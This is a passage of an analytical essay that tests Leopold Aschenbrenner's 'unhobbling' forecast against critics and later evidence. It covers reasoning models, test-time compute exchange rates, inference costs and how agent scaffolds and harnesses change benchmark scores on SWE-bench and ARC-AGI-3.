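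A better reply to the objection is that Aschenbrenner's forecast for unhobbling does not rely on extrapolation. He names three limits (onboarding, test-time compute and computer use) and predicts that developers will remove them. If those three limits are what separates a chatbot from a coworker, his forecast does not depend on developers finding further fixes.

Aschenbrenner says his claim requires only "believing in straight lines on a graph", but this reply makes part of it depend on a judgement about three particular engineering problems. In a footnote, he places the burden of proof on anyone who expects algorithmic progress to halt suddenly after more than a decade of steady improvement. That is reasonable for algorithmic efficiency, where the image-recognition data alone cover nine years, but he cannot use the same argument here, because chain of thought had been in wide use for only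 about two years.

A reader judging this objection after 2024 would need a dated list of new techniques, with the gain from each on an unchanged model. A run of large gains from new kinds of technique would count against the objection. It would gain support if most of the improvement came from pushing one or two known techniques further, at a growing cost. Aschenbrenner's argument would suffer most if developers removed all three limits and the coworker still did not appear, because his list of limits would then have been incomplete.

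### Was GPT-4 as able as a bright high-school student?

Marcus and Kannegieter both think Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-4 with a smart high-schooler hides the possibility that GPT-4 failed at ordinary work because it lacked the ability. In that case, better tools and prompts would have had little unused ability to unlock.

Marcus writes that GPT-4 could do some things better than such a student, some worse, and "very few reliably". He would not hire it as a lifeguard or to work in a restaurant or grocery store, even if it had a robot body. Bright students also do original work, such as science-fair projects, and as far as he knew, GPT-4 did not do such work on its own.

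Kannegieter points out that students can drive, and that people can trust them not to invent court cases for a legal brief or recommend thickening pizza sauce with glue. He argues that a model with their abilities would already be doing much more of their work.

The lifeguard and driver examples are weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast, because it is about jobs that people can do remotely and he allows that robotics may take longer. The legal brief is relevant, because a remote coworker would have to do that kind of work.

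Aschenbrenner accepts that GPT-4 was uneven and attributes most of its failures to hobbling. This is the weakest point in his defence, because if every success is evidence of ability and every failure is evidence of hobbling, nothing could ever show that the model lacked an ability. The label "smart high-schooler" then describes an imaginary GPT-4 with its limits removed rather than the one people used in 2024.

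The METR results partly answer this criticism, since better use and further training brought out more ability in a single base model. But even the best version failed more than 60% of the tasks, and we can't tell from the scores how many of those failures were due to hobbling.

The claim that models have latent abilities does not depend on the comparison with a high-school student, because a model could be far below that level and still improve greatly with the right tools. Aschenbrenner's forecast of an AI coworker depends on it more. He adds a jump of a certain size to a starting point, so if GPT-4 started lower, the same jump would end lower.

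The comparison also leaves out learning. A student who cannot do a job can usually learn it. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner describes a "missing middle" in how models learn. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, after reading a dictionary and teaching materials. But a model had no way to turn what it had just read into lasting skill, as people do with practice. He expected new training methods to make this possible. A critic could fairly say that a system without this ability differs in kind from a student, however well it does in exams.

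Researchers could test directly how much unused ability GPT-4 had by running the original model, with its weights unchanged, in the best scaffolds of 2025 or 2026. If it then did the work of a capable student, the original model already had the ability. If those scaffolds worked only with newer models, most of the ability came from the newer models.

### Are the remaining limits easy to fix?

Kannegieter's most serious objection is that language models cannot reason. In his view they match patterns in their training data, and they fail when a problem is unlike anything in it. He gives four kinds of evidence, current in July 2024:

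- A model trained on statements of the form "A is B" does not learn that B is A. Given "B is", it produces A no more often than it produces a random name. Changing the size of the model or adding data does not help.
- GPT-4 did well at arithmetic with one or two digits but never got above 10% accuracy once the numbers reached five digits.
- On the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that deliberately avoid language, the best model scored 43%. People average 84%.
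- Models could write pieces of code but failed at simple adjustments that relied on the same principles of the programming language.

From this he argues that the techniques on Aschenbrenner's list already require the ability they are meant to unlock. A model with a web browser must still judge when to search and which page to believe. Chain of thought works only if the model picks the right intermediate questions and answers each correctly. RLHF has improved models, but he sees no reason to think it will stop them from making things up.

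This goes too far as a general argument. Chain-of-thought prompts raised scores on mathematics, so models must often have been able to choose useful steps. Arithmetic is also a poor example of a deep deficit, because most people cannot multiply five-digit numbers in their heads either, and a calculator solves the problem for both people and models. ARC is much better evidence, because its puzzles require the disputed ability and no obvious tool supplies it.

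Aschenbrenner replies mainly by pointing to past predictions. He says critics have repeatedly claimed that deep learning would never do certain things, which models then did. In January 2023, after GPT-3.5 got a D on his midterm exam, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterms by 2029. GPT-4 got an A about two months later.

The history of MATH is his more important example, and it partly supports the critics. The 2021 paper that introduced the benchmark said that larger models alone would not be a practical route to mathematical reasoning and that new algorithms would probably be necessary. Within about a year, the best score had risen from 5% to 50%. The largest version of Minerva reached 50.3% through fine-tuning on scientific papers and majority voting among 64 attempts at each problem. The 2021 prediction was much too pessimistic if it meant that progress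 would be slow, but the result did depend on more than size. It therefore fits the unhobbling argument better than the view that scale alone is enough.

Kannegieter replies that this history is selective, because weak reasoning and fabricated answers had been problems in deep learning throughout. He thinks fabrication, usually called hallucination, matters most for agents, because an AI that invents a result while doing research will base its next experiments on it.

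If a model gets each step of a project right 90% of the time, and one error ruins the project, it finishes ten steps only about 35% of the time. If it also notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, each step becomes 99% reliable, and it finishes about 90% of the time. Aschenbrenner hoped reinforcement learning would teach models to correct their own mistakes. Kannegieter doubts it, because he thinks a model with no internal picture of the world cannot tell when its output makes no sense.

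Training of this kind also needs a way to tell good work from bad. Aschenbrenner's precedent is AlphaGo, which learned from human games of Go and then improved by playing millions of games against itself, each ending in a clear win or loss. Kannegieter notes that the talk Aschenbrenner cites on the subject makes the point that most tasks given to language models have no such reward. The objection is a good one, and it implies that reinforcement learning should help a great deal in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer, and much less with tasks like writing a business plan.

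The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Kannegieter thinks these obstacles will take new tools and more time to overcome, but that none is inherently unsolvable. He notes that even with a ten-year delay, AGI would arrive well before the average forecast among AI researchers. Aschenbrenner concedes that long-horizon work will need a new kind of training. They disagree about whether that training is a small addition to an existing model or a research programme of its own.

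Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) accepts unhobbling but not all of Aschenbrenner's conclusions. It agrees that limits such as the lack of memory and tools are easy to overcome and will soon be gone, and that AI will outsmart people before long. But it rejects the explosion of technical progress that Aschenbrenner expects to follow, because building power stations and robot factories takes time and data are running short.

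Much of what skilled people know is in their heads and not on the internet, and Nautilus observes that a computer "can't learn from what isn't there". Unhobbling a model with a prompt or a scaffold can't release knowledge the model never had. Aschenbrenner could answer that a new employee also lacks this knowledge and learns it on the job. But a new employee learns much of it by watching colleagues and making mistakes, while Aschenbrenner proposed having the model read the company's documents.

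Later evidence could help show how deep the deficits were. Sharp improvement on new ARC-type puzzles would cast serious doubt on Kannegieter's claim that models cannot reason. If the improvement came from a better prompt or scaffold, it would support Aschenbrenner's view that the ability was already present. Improvement from a short course of reinforcement learning would support that view more weakly. If the improvement took reinforcement learning on a scale comparable to pretraining, the deficit was real, even though developers found a way to remove it. If agents with full access to a company's files still worked like newcomers after a month, the missing knowledge was probably never in the files.

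## How much did longer reasoning add?

Aschenbrenner expected developers to remove three limits, but he put numbers on only one, the lack of test-time compute. He estimated that 4 more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of test-time compute might be worth about 3 OOMs of pretraining, and he calls this the "test-time compute overhang". It is his most specific prediction about unhobbling, and it can now be tested against the results of reasoning models.

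### From tokens to working months

Situational Awareness treats each token as a word of silent thought. It assumes a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week. The last column below applies those two assumptions to each row.

| Tokens of reasoning | Extra test-time compute | Human equivalent in the essay | Range at 100 tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | none (GPT-4 in 2024) | a few minutes | 1–10 minutes |
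| Thousands | 1 OOM | half an hour | 10 minutes to 1.7 hours |
| Tens of thousands | 2 OOMs | half a workday | 1.7–17 hours |
| Hundreds of thousands | 3 OOMs | a workweek | 17–167 hours |
| Millions | 4 OOMs | multiple months | 4–42 working weeks |

At 100 tokens a minute, a million tokens take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. "Multiple months" therefore needs at least two million tokens. The table is still consistent, because four orders of magnitude more than 300 tokens is 3 million, or about twelve working weeks.

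Aschenbrenner converted thinking time into an equivalent amount of pretraining compute using a ratio from research on the board game Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained neural networks to play Hex with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. The network suggests promising moves, and a search then explores what might follow from them. More training compute improves the network's suggestions, while more test-time compute lets the program explore more positions before it moves.

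Jones trained about 200 networks on boards of different sizes. On the largest board, 9 × 9, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed a roughly 15-fold cut in test-time compute with no loss of playing strength. A factor of 15 is about 1.2 OOMs, so 4 OOMs of extra test-time compute would replace 4 ÷ 1.2, or about 3.3, OOMs of training compute, which Aschenbrenner rounds down to 3.

There are good reasons to doubt that language models would get the same rate. Jones varied the search from 1 position to 512, a range of 2.7 OOMs, so a forecast for 4 OOMs goes beyond the data. For any one network, the benefit of more search followed an S-shaped curve and eventually levelled off. Hex also has exact rules and a definite winner. A program that looks ten moves ahead can calculate exactly what the board will look like, whereas a model planning a software project can only predict, with some error,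 what each step will lead to. Jones also warned that the smooth relation between compute and strength might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

AlphaZero had also used the same kind of search throughout its training, while GPT-4 had not been trained to reason at length. Aschenbrenner knew this, so he made the gain conditional on teaching models a few extra skills.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI released the first model of this type on 12 September 2024, three months after the essay. Aschenbrenner had guessed in his interview with Patel that it would take six months to three years. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes o1 as a model that uses reinforcement learning to improve its own chain of thought. Broadly, the model writes out its reasoning on a problem, and training reinforces the kinds of reasoning that lead to good answers.

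OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1, but it said the model learned to notice and correct mistakes, break a hard step into easier ones, and abandon an approach that isn't working. Aschenbrenner's list of missing skills was almost the same. He had also guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough, and that looks right for the earliest reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks they probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from. That estimate doesn't show whether the training taught new abilities or only exposed old ones.

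The table compares o1 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, with one attempt per question. AIME is a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions, and MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 65.1 |
| MATH | 60.3% | 94.8% | 34.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 |
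| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% | 2.8 |

OpenAI also published a chart of o1's AIME accuracy against the time it spent thinking. Accuracy rose in roughly a straight line on a logarithmic time axis. About 100 times more thinking took the score from around 20% to around 80%, or about 30 points for each tenfold increase and 9 points for each doubling. Gaining those 9 points takes only 500 extra tokens when the model goes from 500 to 1,000, but 500,000 extra when it goes from 500,000 to a million.

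No percentage can keep rising like this, and o1's results show the returns shrinking near the top. With 64 attempts at each AIME problem and a majority vote, it scored 83%. With 1,000 attempts and a trained scoring system to choose among them, it scored 93%. That was 19 points more than with a single attempt, or about 6 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Making independent attempts uses compute differently from extending one chain of thought, but here too each further point took much more compute.

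### One order of magnitude, not three

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much pretraining compute a model without this kind of reasoning would need to match a reasoning model's benchmark score. Like Davidson and colleagues, they used the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), but they estimated it from an S-shaped curve rather than the straight line that Davidson and colleagues had sometimes used. They fitted the curve to the training compute and benchmark scores of a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.

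On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its pretraining compute to match o1 at its highest reasoning setting. Some estimates for other tests and other pairs of models were above 10 times. Estimates comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of around 10.

Ho and Berg call these estimates highly uncertain. They had to guess which model each reasoning model was built from, and some test questions may have leaked into the training data. Their curve also leaves out ordinary improvements in pretraining, so the true gain from reasoning could be larger than they estimate.

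The measured gain was equivalent to about 10 times more training compute, or 1 OOM, while Aschenbrenner had suggested 3. But he expected 3 only after models had used all 4 OOMs of extra thinking, and the early reasoning models had used less than half of that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2–3 times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking turned off, and turning it on multiplied the output by another 10–20. The combined increase was a factor of 20–60, or 1.3–1.8 OOMs. At the Hex rate, that should have been equivalent to 12–30 times more training compute. The measured value is slightly lower, but the difference is well within the error.

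The comparison overstates the support for the prediction, though, because the tenfold gain includes what the model learned from reinforcement learning as well as the benefit of longer thinking. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and found that training and extra thinking contributed about equally, which would make each a factor of roughly 3. In that case, 10–20 times more tokens had the same effect as about 3 times more pretraining, so 2–2.6 OOMs of thinking were equivalent to 1 OOM of pretraining. At that rate, 4 OOMs of thinking would be equivalent to 1.5–2 OOMs of pretraining, about half of what the essay suggested. This calculation combines rough estimates, so it can only suggest that the Hex rate was optimistic.

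By 2026, evaluators were giving models token budgets as large as those in the bottom row of Aschenbrenner's table. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 leading models for the UK's AI Security Institute, allowing 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt at a task, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. On several benchmarks, including research-level mathematics, computer security and work in a command-line terminal, scores kept rising well past those limits. At large budgets, newer models also did better than older ones and solved harder tasks. So at least part of the overhang was real, and later models could use more of it.

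But these budgets count everything a model reads as well as writes, and an agent rereads much of its earlier work at each step, so they are not equivalent to months of thought. McFadyen and colleagues capped the reasoning before any single step at 16,000 tokens, because other researchers had found that accuracy on one of the benchmarks peaked there. At 100 tokens a minute, that is 2 hours and 40 minutes. The models reached millions of tokens by alternating short periods of reasoning with actions and new attempts, and on many tasks software reported whether each attempt had succeeded. A person working alone for three months would rarely get such prompt feedback.

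### When is a bigger model the better buy?

The exchange rate varies widely between questions, which an average doesn't show. A month before o1 appeared, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked whether a developer with a fixed amount of compute should train a larger model or let a smaller one think longer. On the MATH benchmark, they compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once.

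They gave the small model extra compute in two ways. In one, the model revised its own answers several times. In the other, it produced many partial solutions, and a verifier rated each step and picked the most promising ones to continue. Revision worked best on easy questions, where the first answer was often nearly right. Hard questions needed more variety, so it helped to make some fresh attempts as well. Choosing the method to suit the question matched the accuracy of picking the best of many independent answers, with as little as a quarter of the compute.

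How much thinking the small model can afford depends on how much people will use it. If training costs X and running the small model costs Y, the model with 14 times the parameters costs 14X + 14Y. The small model can match that total by spending 14Y + 13X on its answers. X is large compared with Y for a model that answers few questions, and small for one that serves millions of people. Snell and colleagues tried three cases:

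| Tokens generated in use, as a multiple of pretraining tokens | Compute per question available to the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 258 times its normal amount |
| 0.79 | about 63 times |
| 22 | about 16 times |

Letting the small model think longer usually worked better than using the larger model on easy and medium questions, or when there were few questions to answer. The larger model did better on the hardest questions, and often when there were many to answer. Extra thinking hardly helped with problems that the small model almost never got right. This counts against a simple version of the overhang, in which a model that fails at a research problem in five minutes would succeed given three months.

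The comparison favours the small model in some respects. The larger model had no extra thinking time and had seen no more training text than the small one, which is not the best way to use a bigger training budget. Snell and colleagues also did not count the computation used to judge each question's difficulty, which took 2,048 sample answers per question. But the small model needed special training to revise its answers, because prompting alone did not work. Snell and colleagues expected future models to be better at revising, and reasoning models soon were.

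Later studies of open models found that, in mathematics, extra computation at answer time could make up for even larger differences in model size. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, using the best search method, beat one with 405 billion on 500 problems from MATH. The best method depended heavily on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the question. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated over 30 billion tokens with eight models and also found that no method was always best, although the best achievable score kept rising with more computation.

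### Paying again for every question

The CEG leaves out running costs, and a long chain of thought raises them for every question. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) thinks most of what reasoning models have achieved comes from this extra spending.

Ord looked at the same two Claude models that Ho and Berg did. For each benchmark, he plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through them. The older model's score lay a little below the line. That gap is how much reinforcement learning had improved answers of the same length, and Ord attributes the rest of the gain to the newer model writing more.

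| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's, and so cost about 30 times as much.

Ho and Berg attributed only about half of the gain to extra thinking. They credited training with all of the improvement in the version with extended thinking turned off, even though that version also wrote longer answers. Ord's method corrects for this. The two estimates also use different units, since Ord measures the gain in percentage points and Ho and Berg measure it in equivalent pretraining compute. Ord concedes that a straight line exaggerates the effect of length on Mock AIME, where the older model scored close to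 zero, but says that with a curve the effect is still larger than the effect of training.

His result fits Aschenbrenner's account of the mechanism quite well. A little reinforcement learning made long chains of thought productive, and most of the gain then came from their length. But the result weakens the comparison with pretraining, because more pretraining improves even short answers, while this gain lasts only as long as the user pays for the extra tokens. Pretraining can also raise the cost of each answer, though, because larger models cost more to run.

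Ord thinks reinforcement learning scales poorly as a way to make models reason better in the same number of tokens, which would avoid the running cost of longer reasoning. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which sets out his argument and replies to it, he compared OpenAI's chart of o1's thinking time with a matching chart for training. 100 times more thinking raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, ten times more of it raises the score about as much as three times more thinking, and matching 100 times more thinking takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

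The early increases still added little to total training compute, because reinforcement learning began as such a small part of it. Ord estimates that a developer could multiply reinforcement learning compute by 10 or even 100 before the total doubled. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly 10.

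Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks often need longer outputs, which cost more, but disputes how long the extra cost lasts. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by very roughly 5–10 times a year, as developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, make reasoning more concise and buy more efficient chips. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Because its tokens were more expensive, the cost fell about threefold over those eight months, equivalent to about fivefold over a year.

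If costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a 30-fold increase in cost disappears in one and a half to two years. Epoch AI admits that the trend may slow. Small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so the real savings could be smaller. Below a certain size, a model may also be unable to work as a general agent.

It also gives reasons to doubt Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of both charts, and each chart has only a few points. In another study, at a much smaller scale, one training method improved more than twice as fast with compute as a common alternative. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning more efficient while it was a small part of the budget, so the slope may have improved since o1.

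The reply is convincing about last year's abilities, but less so about the newest ones. A user who wants the best available model pays the high price at each release, even if older models get cheaper. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (March 2026) reported that companies' total spending on AI was rising even as the price of generating text fell, and that higher-than-expected running costs were reducing Anthropic's margins. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025, and spent $2.7 billion on compute to run its models and $4.1 billion on compute for research and development. If each query had taken ten times the compute, with no other change, running the models would have cost $27 billion, six times Anthropic's revenue.

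A model can also produce longer outputs because it is doing a larger task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes counting a gain as inference scaling only if the model's cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same work. If a model uses 100 times more tokens on a task that takes a person 100 times longer, its relative cost has not risen. The test suits Aschenbrenner's table, which matches tokens to human working time. The AI coworker he describes could use millions of tokens on a project and still cost much less than several months' salary. Ord's benchmark comparison does meet the test for inference scaling, because the questions stayed the same while the cost rose.

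### Where thinking longer adds least

Kannegieter expected reinforcement learning to help most with problems that have checkable answers, and later results broadly agree. But the gains extend beyond mathematics and code. When Ho and Berg compared reasoning models with their predecessors on every benchmark Epoch AI tracks, only about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points.

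Two of the benchmarks where scores hardly changed test creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken. Short stories are harder to grade objectively than equations, so it is harder to train a model to write better ones. The photograph test depends partly on how well the model interprets images. These explanations are only rough. On AidanBench, which asks for many original answers to open-ended questions, several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a model without reasoning that was known for its writing and was probably trained with more compute.

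Longer reasoning does little to help models recall facts. *OptimalThinkingBench*, as *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises it, covers 72 domains in which thinking brings little or no benefit, such as simple factual questions and general knowledge. Algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, logic and strategy games usually do benefit. A model can work out a multiplication it has never seen, but if it doesn't know when a treaty was signed, thinking longer won't help. This may be why o1 gained 33 points in physics and only 8 in biology.

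Several studies in 2026 tested the same model with thinking turned on and off, which avoids doubt about which two models to compare. In *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (2026), thinking raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B, an open Chinese model, by 26.1 points on a mathematics exam for teachers, but used about 3,800 more characters per question. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on tasks about individual characters, such as recognising palindromes. When the prompt included one example, a slightly smaller Qwen model scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.886 with it. Google's Gemma4-31B did equally well either way on four of the tasks, though its scores on them were already close to perfect.

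The type of reasoning matters as well. On questions about sets of everyday photographs in *MMR-Life* (2026), models that wrote more tended to score higher, and scores rose with the logarithm of length, as they had for o1. Larger thinking budgets helped with analogies but not with induction, where the model has to find a general rule from examples. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) looked at questions about what other people believe. More reasoning effort made no significant difference on two simpler benchmarks, and long reasoning hurt performance when the questions became more complex.

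Longer reasoning can also make an answer worse. Models often keep reasoning after they have found the correct solution and sometimes change it to a wrong one, according to earlier work reviewed in *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026).

Many of these results come from fairly small open models, and the largest commercial ones may handle the same tasks better. Benchmarks, however, are biased in favor of reasoning models, because most consist of self-contained questions with answers that software can mark, and reasoning models do best on those. The finding that 90% of benchmarks improved is therefore weak evidence about the parts of an office job that have no answer key, such as judging which of two projects a company should drop.

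## How much do tools and scaffolds add to the same model?

However long a model reasons, it still only produces text. To fix a bug in a real program, it also has to open files, run code and read the error messages, and a scaffold lets it do that. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, describe an early scaffold for programming. It works in a loop:

1. The software gives the model a description of the bug, some instructions and a list of commands.
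2. The model writes a short thought and one command, for example to open a file or change a few lines.
3. The software runs the command and adds the result to the model's context.
4. To save space, the software shortens every result except the last five to a single line.
5. The model reads the updated context and writes its next command. This goes on until it submits its work or exceeds a budget of $4, in which case the software submits whatever edits exist.

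Scaffolds differ mainly in the tools they give the model and in how they handle the history of its earlier work. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares several scaffolds ("harness" is another word for scaffold). Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has separate tools for searching and editing files, and it automatically condenses the history when it gets long (developers call this compaction). mini-SWE-agent has only a command line and never trims the history.

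### GPT-4 and Devin

Aschenbrenner's main example of an agent scaffold uses SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems from popular Python projects. Each problem comes with tests, and a solution counts only if the code passes all of them. He writes that GPT-4 solves about 2% of the problems, and 14–23% with the scaffold of Devin, an agent made by Cognition.

The two ends of that range come from different experiments. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen problems, or 13.86%, given only the problem description and the code. The 23% comes from another 100 problems, for which Cognition also gave Devin the tests its solution had to pass. This helps a lot. For example, one test checks the exact wording of an error message, which an agent could not guess from the description. Cognition says the 23% is not comparable with other SWE-bench results.

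The model behind the 2% figure worked without an agent, writing each fix in one go without running any code. Contrary Research, an investment research publisher, gives scores of 1.7% for GPT-4 and 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude 2. According to Cognition, Claude 2 got that score when the testers told it exactly which files to edit, and GPT-4's score appears to come from the same setting. Devin wasn't told which files to edit. Claude 2 solved 1.96% when a search program picked the files for it.

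Cognition also doesn't say that Devin ran on GPT-4. It mentions only Devin's "underlying models" in its report, so part of the improvement may have come from a better model, and the example can't show what a scaffold adds to GPT-4.

Yang and colleagues had published a proper comparison a month before the essay, using the same version of GPT-4 Turbo throughout. On the full benchmark, the model solved 1.31% of the problems when it answered in one go with files from a search program, and 12.47% when it worked in SWE-agent. So Aschenbrenner was roughly right about the lower end of his range, although his evidence didn't establish it.

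On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 problems, they also tested a simpler agent with an ordinary command line:

| Set-up for GPT-4 Turbo | Problems solved | Average cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Search program, one answer | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Loop with an ordinary command line | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 18.00% | $1.67 |

Letting the model act and see the results added 8 points and made each solution about 11 times as expensive. SWE-agent's special tools then added another 7 points at little extra cost.

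Those tools mostly kept GPT-4 from making its usual mistakes. A file viewer showed at most 100 lines at a time, and an editor rejected changes that broke the code's syntax. The score fell to 10.3% without the editing tool, and to 12.7% when the viewer showed whole files. A badly designed tool could also lower the score. When a search command showed matches one by one, the model looked through every match, sometimes until it ran out of budget or context, and solved 12.0% of the tasks, compared with 15.7% when it had no search command.

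### Large gaps in 2025

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), written for Epoch AI, concludes that the scaffold determines the score as much as the model does. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people have checked for clarity and fairness. A custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on this set from 62.3% to 70.2%. GPT-4o scored 23% with the SWE-agent scaffold and 33.2% with the Agentless scaffold.

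DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% in Epoch AI's tests and 57.6% in DeepSeek's own, which used the Agentless scaffold. Brand and Denain noticed that some models often failed to use Epoch AI's tools at all. Some of the 25-point gap may therefore come from Epoch AI's tools suiting the model badly rather than from any special strength in Agentless.

Even larger gaps appeared on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project to test agents under standard conditions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 and covered nine models and nine benchmarks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects some of the results. On a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the problems with SWE-agent and 34% with the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12% with the same two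 scaffolds.

These gaps depend as much on the weak scaffold as on the strong one. SWE-agent appears to add 34 points when compared with a general-purpose scaffold that is poorly suited to programming, but it might add nothing over a competent one.

### GPT-6 Astra and its memory

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, released in 2026, consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

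ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model in two harnesses, both published on the day the model was released in September 2026. The headline scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, but they come from different reasoning-effort settings. The table compares the two harnesses at the same settings.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
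|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction when the conversation gets long.

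Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why this matters, using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game afresh. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

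Because Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, its gain of 36 points at maximum effort must come from how the software handled its memory. The adapter supplied no strategy for the games. This is a good example of unhobbling in Aschenbrenner's sense, since the model could play the games but kept losing its earlier reasoning. The adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens on games that Astra solved in both harnesses.

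But the Standard harness is an unusual baseline, because OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and its products also preserve it. The adapter therefore mostly restores the conditions in which the models normally run. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with one.

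The better model raised the score more than the harness did. In the Standard harness, Sol had scored 7.8% on the non-public games, and Astra scored 55 points higher. Many news reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this comparison counts the harness as part of the model's improvement.

Claude Opus 5 may have gained even more. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that an open-source harness raised the model's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, though the higher score is the harness developers' own figure. Extra software doesn't always help. One of the ARC-AGI-3 systems that won a prize from ARC Prize (2026) got its top score with all its additional machinery switched off.

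### Paying for more attempts

Some scaffolds improve results by making a model try many times. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes such a system for an earlier set of ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few examples of a pattern and applies it to a new grid. The system produces up to 29 solutions to each puzzle, some by reasoning about the grid as text and others by looking at an image of it or writing a program. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the reasoning and choose two final answers.

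Land's system scored 72.9% at $38.99 a puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone, at the same reasoning setting, scored 52.9% at $1.90. The system therefore gained 20 percentage points for about 20 times the cost, though failures in OpenAI's service inflated the bill by forcing many repeated requests.

The comparison also doesn't quite hold the model fixed. GPT-5.2 supplied 21 of the 29 solutions, Google's Gemini 3 seven and Claude Opus 4.5 one. Land also compares his system with "standalone" Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0%, but his results table lists that entry as a refinement system built by another company, Poetiq.

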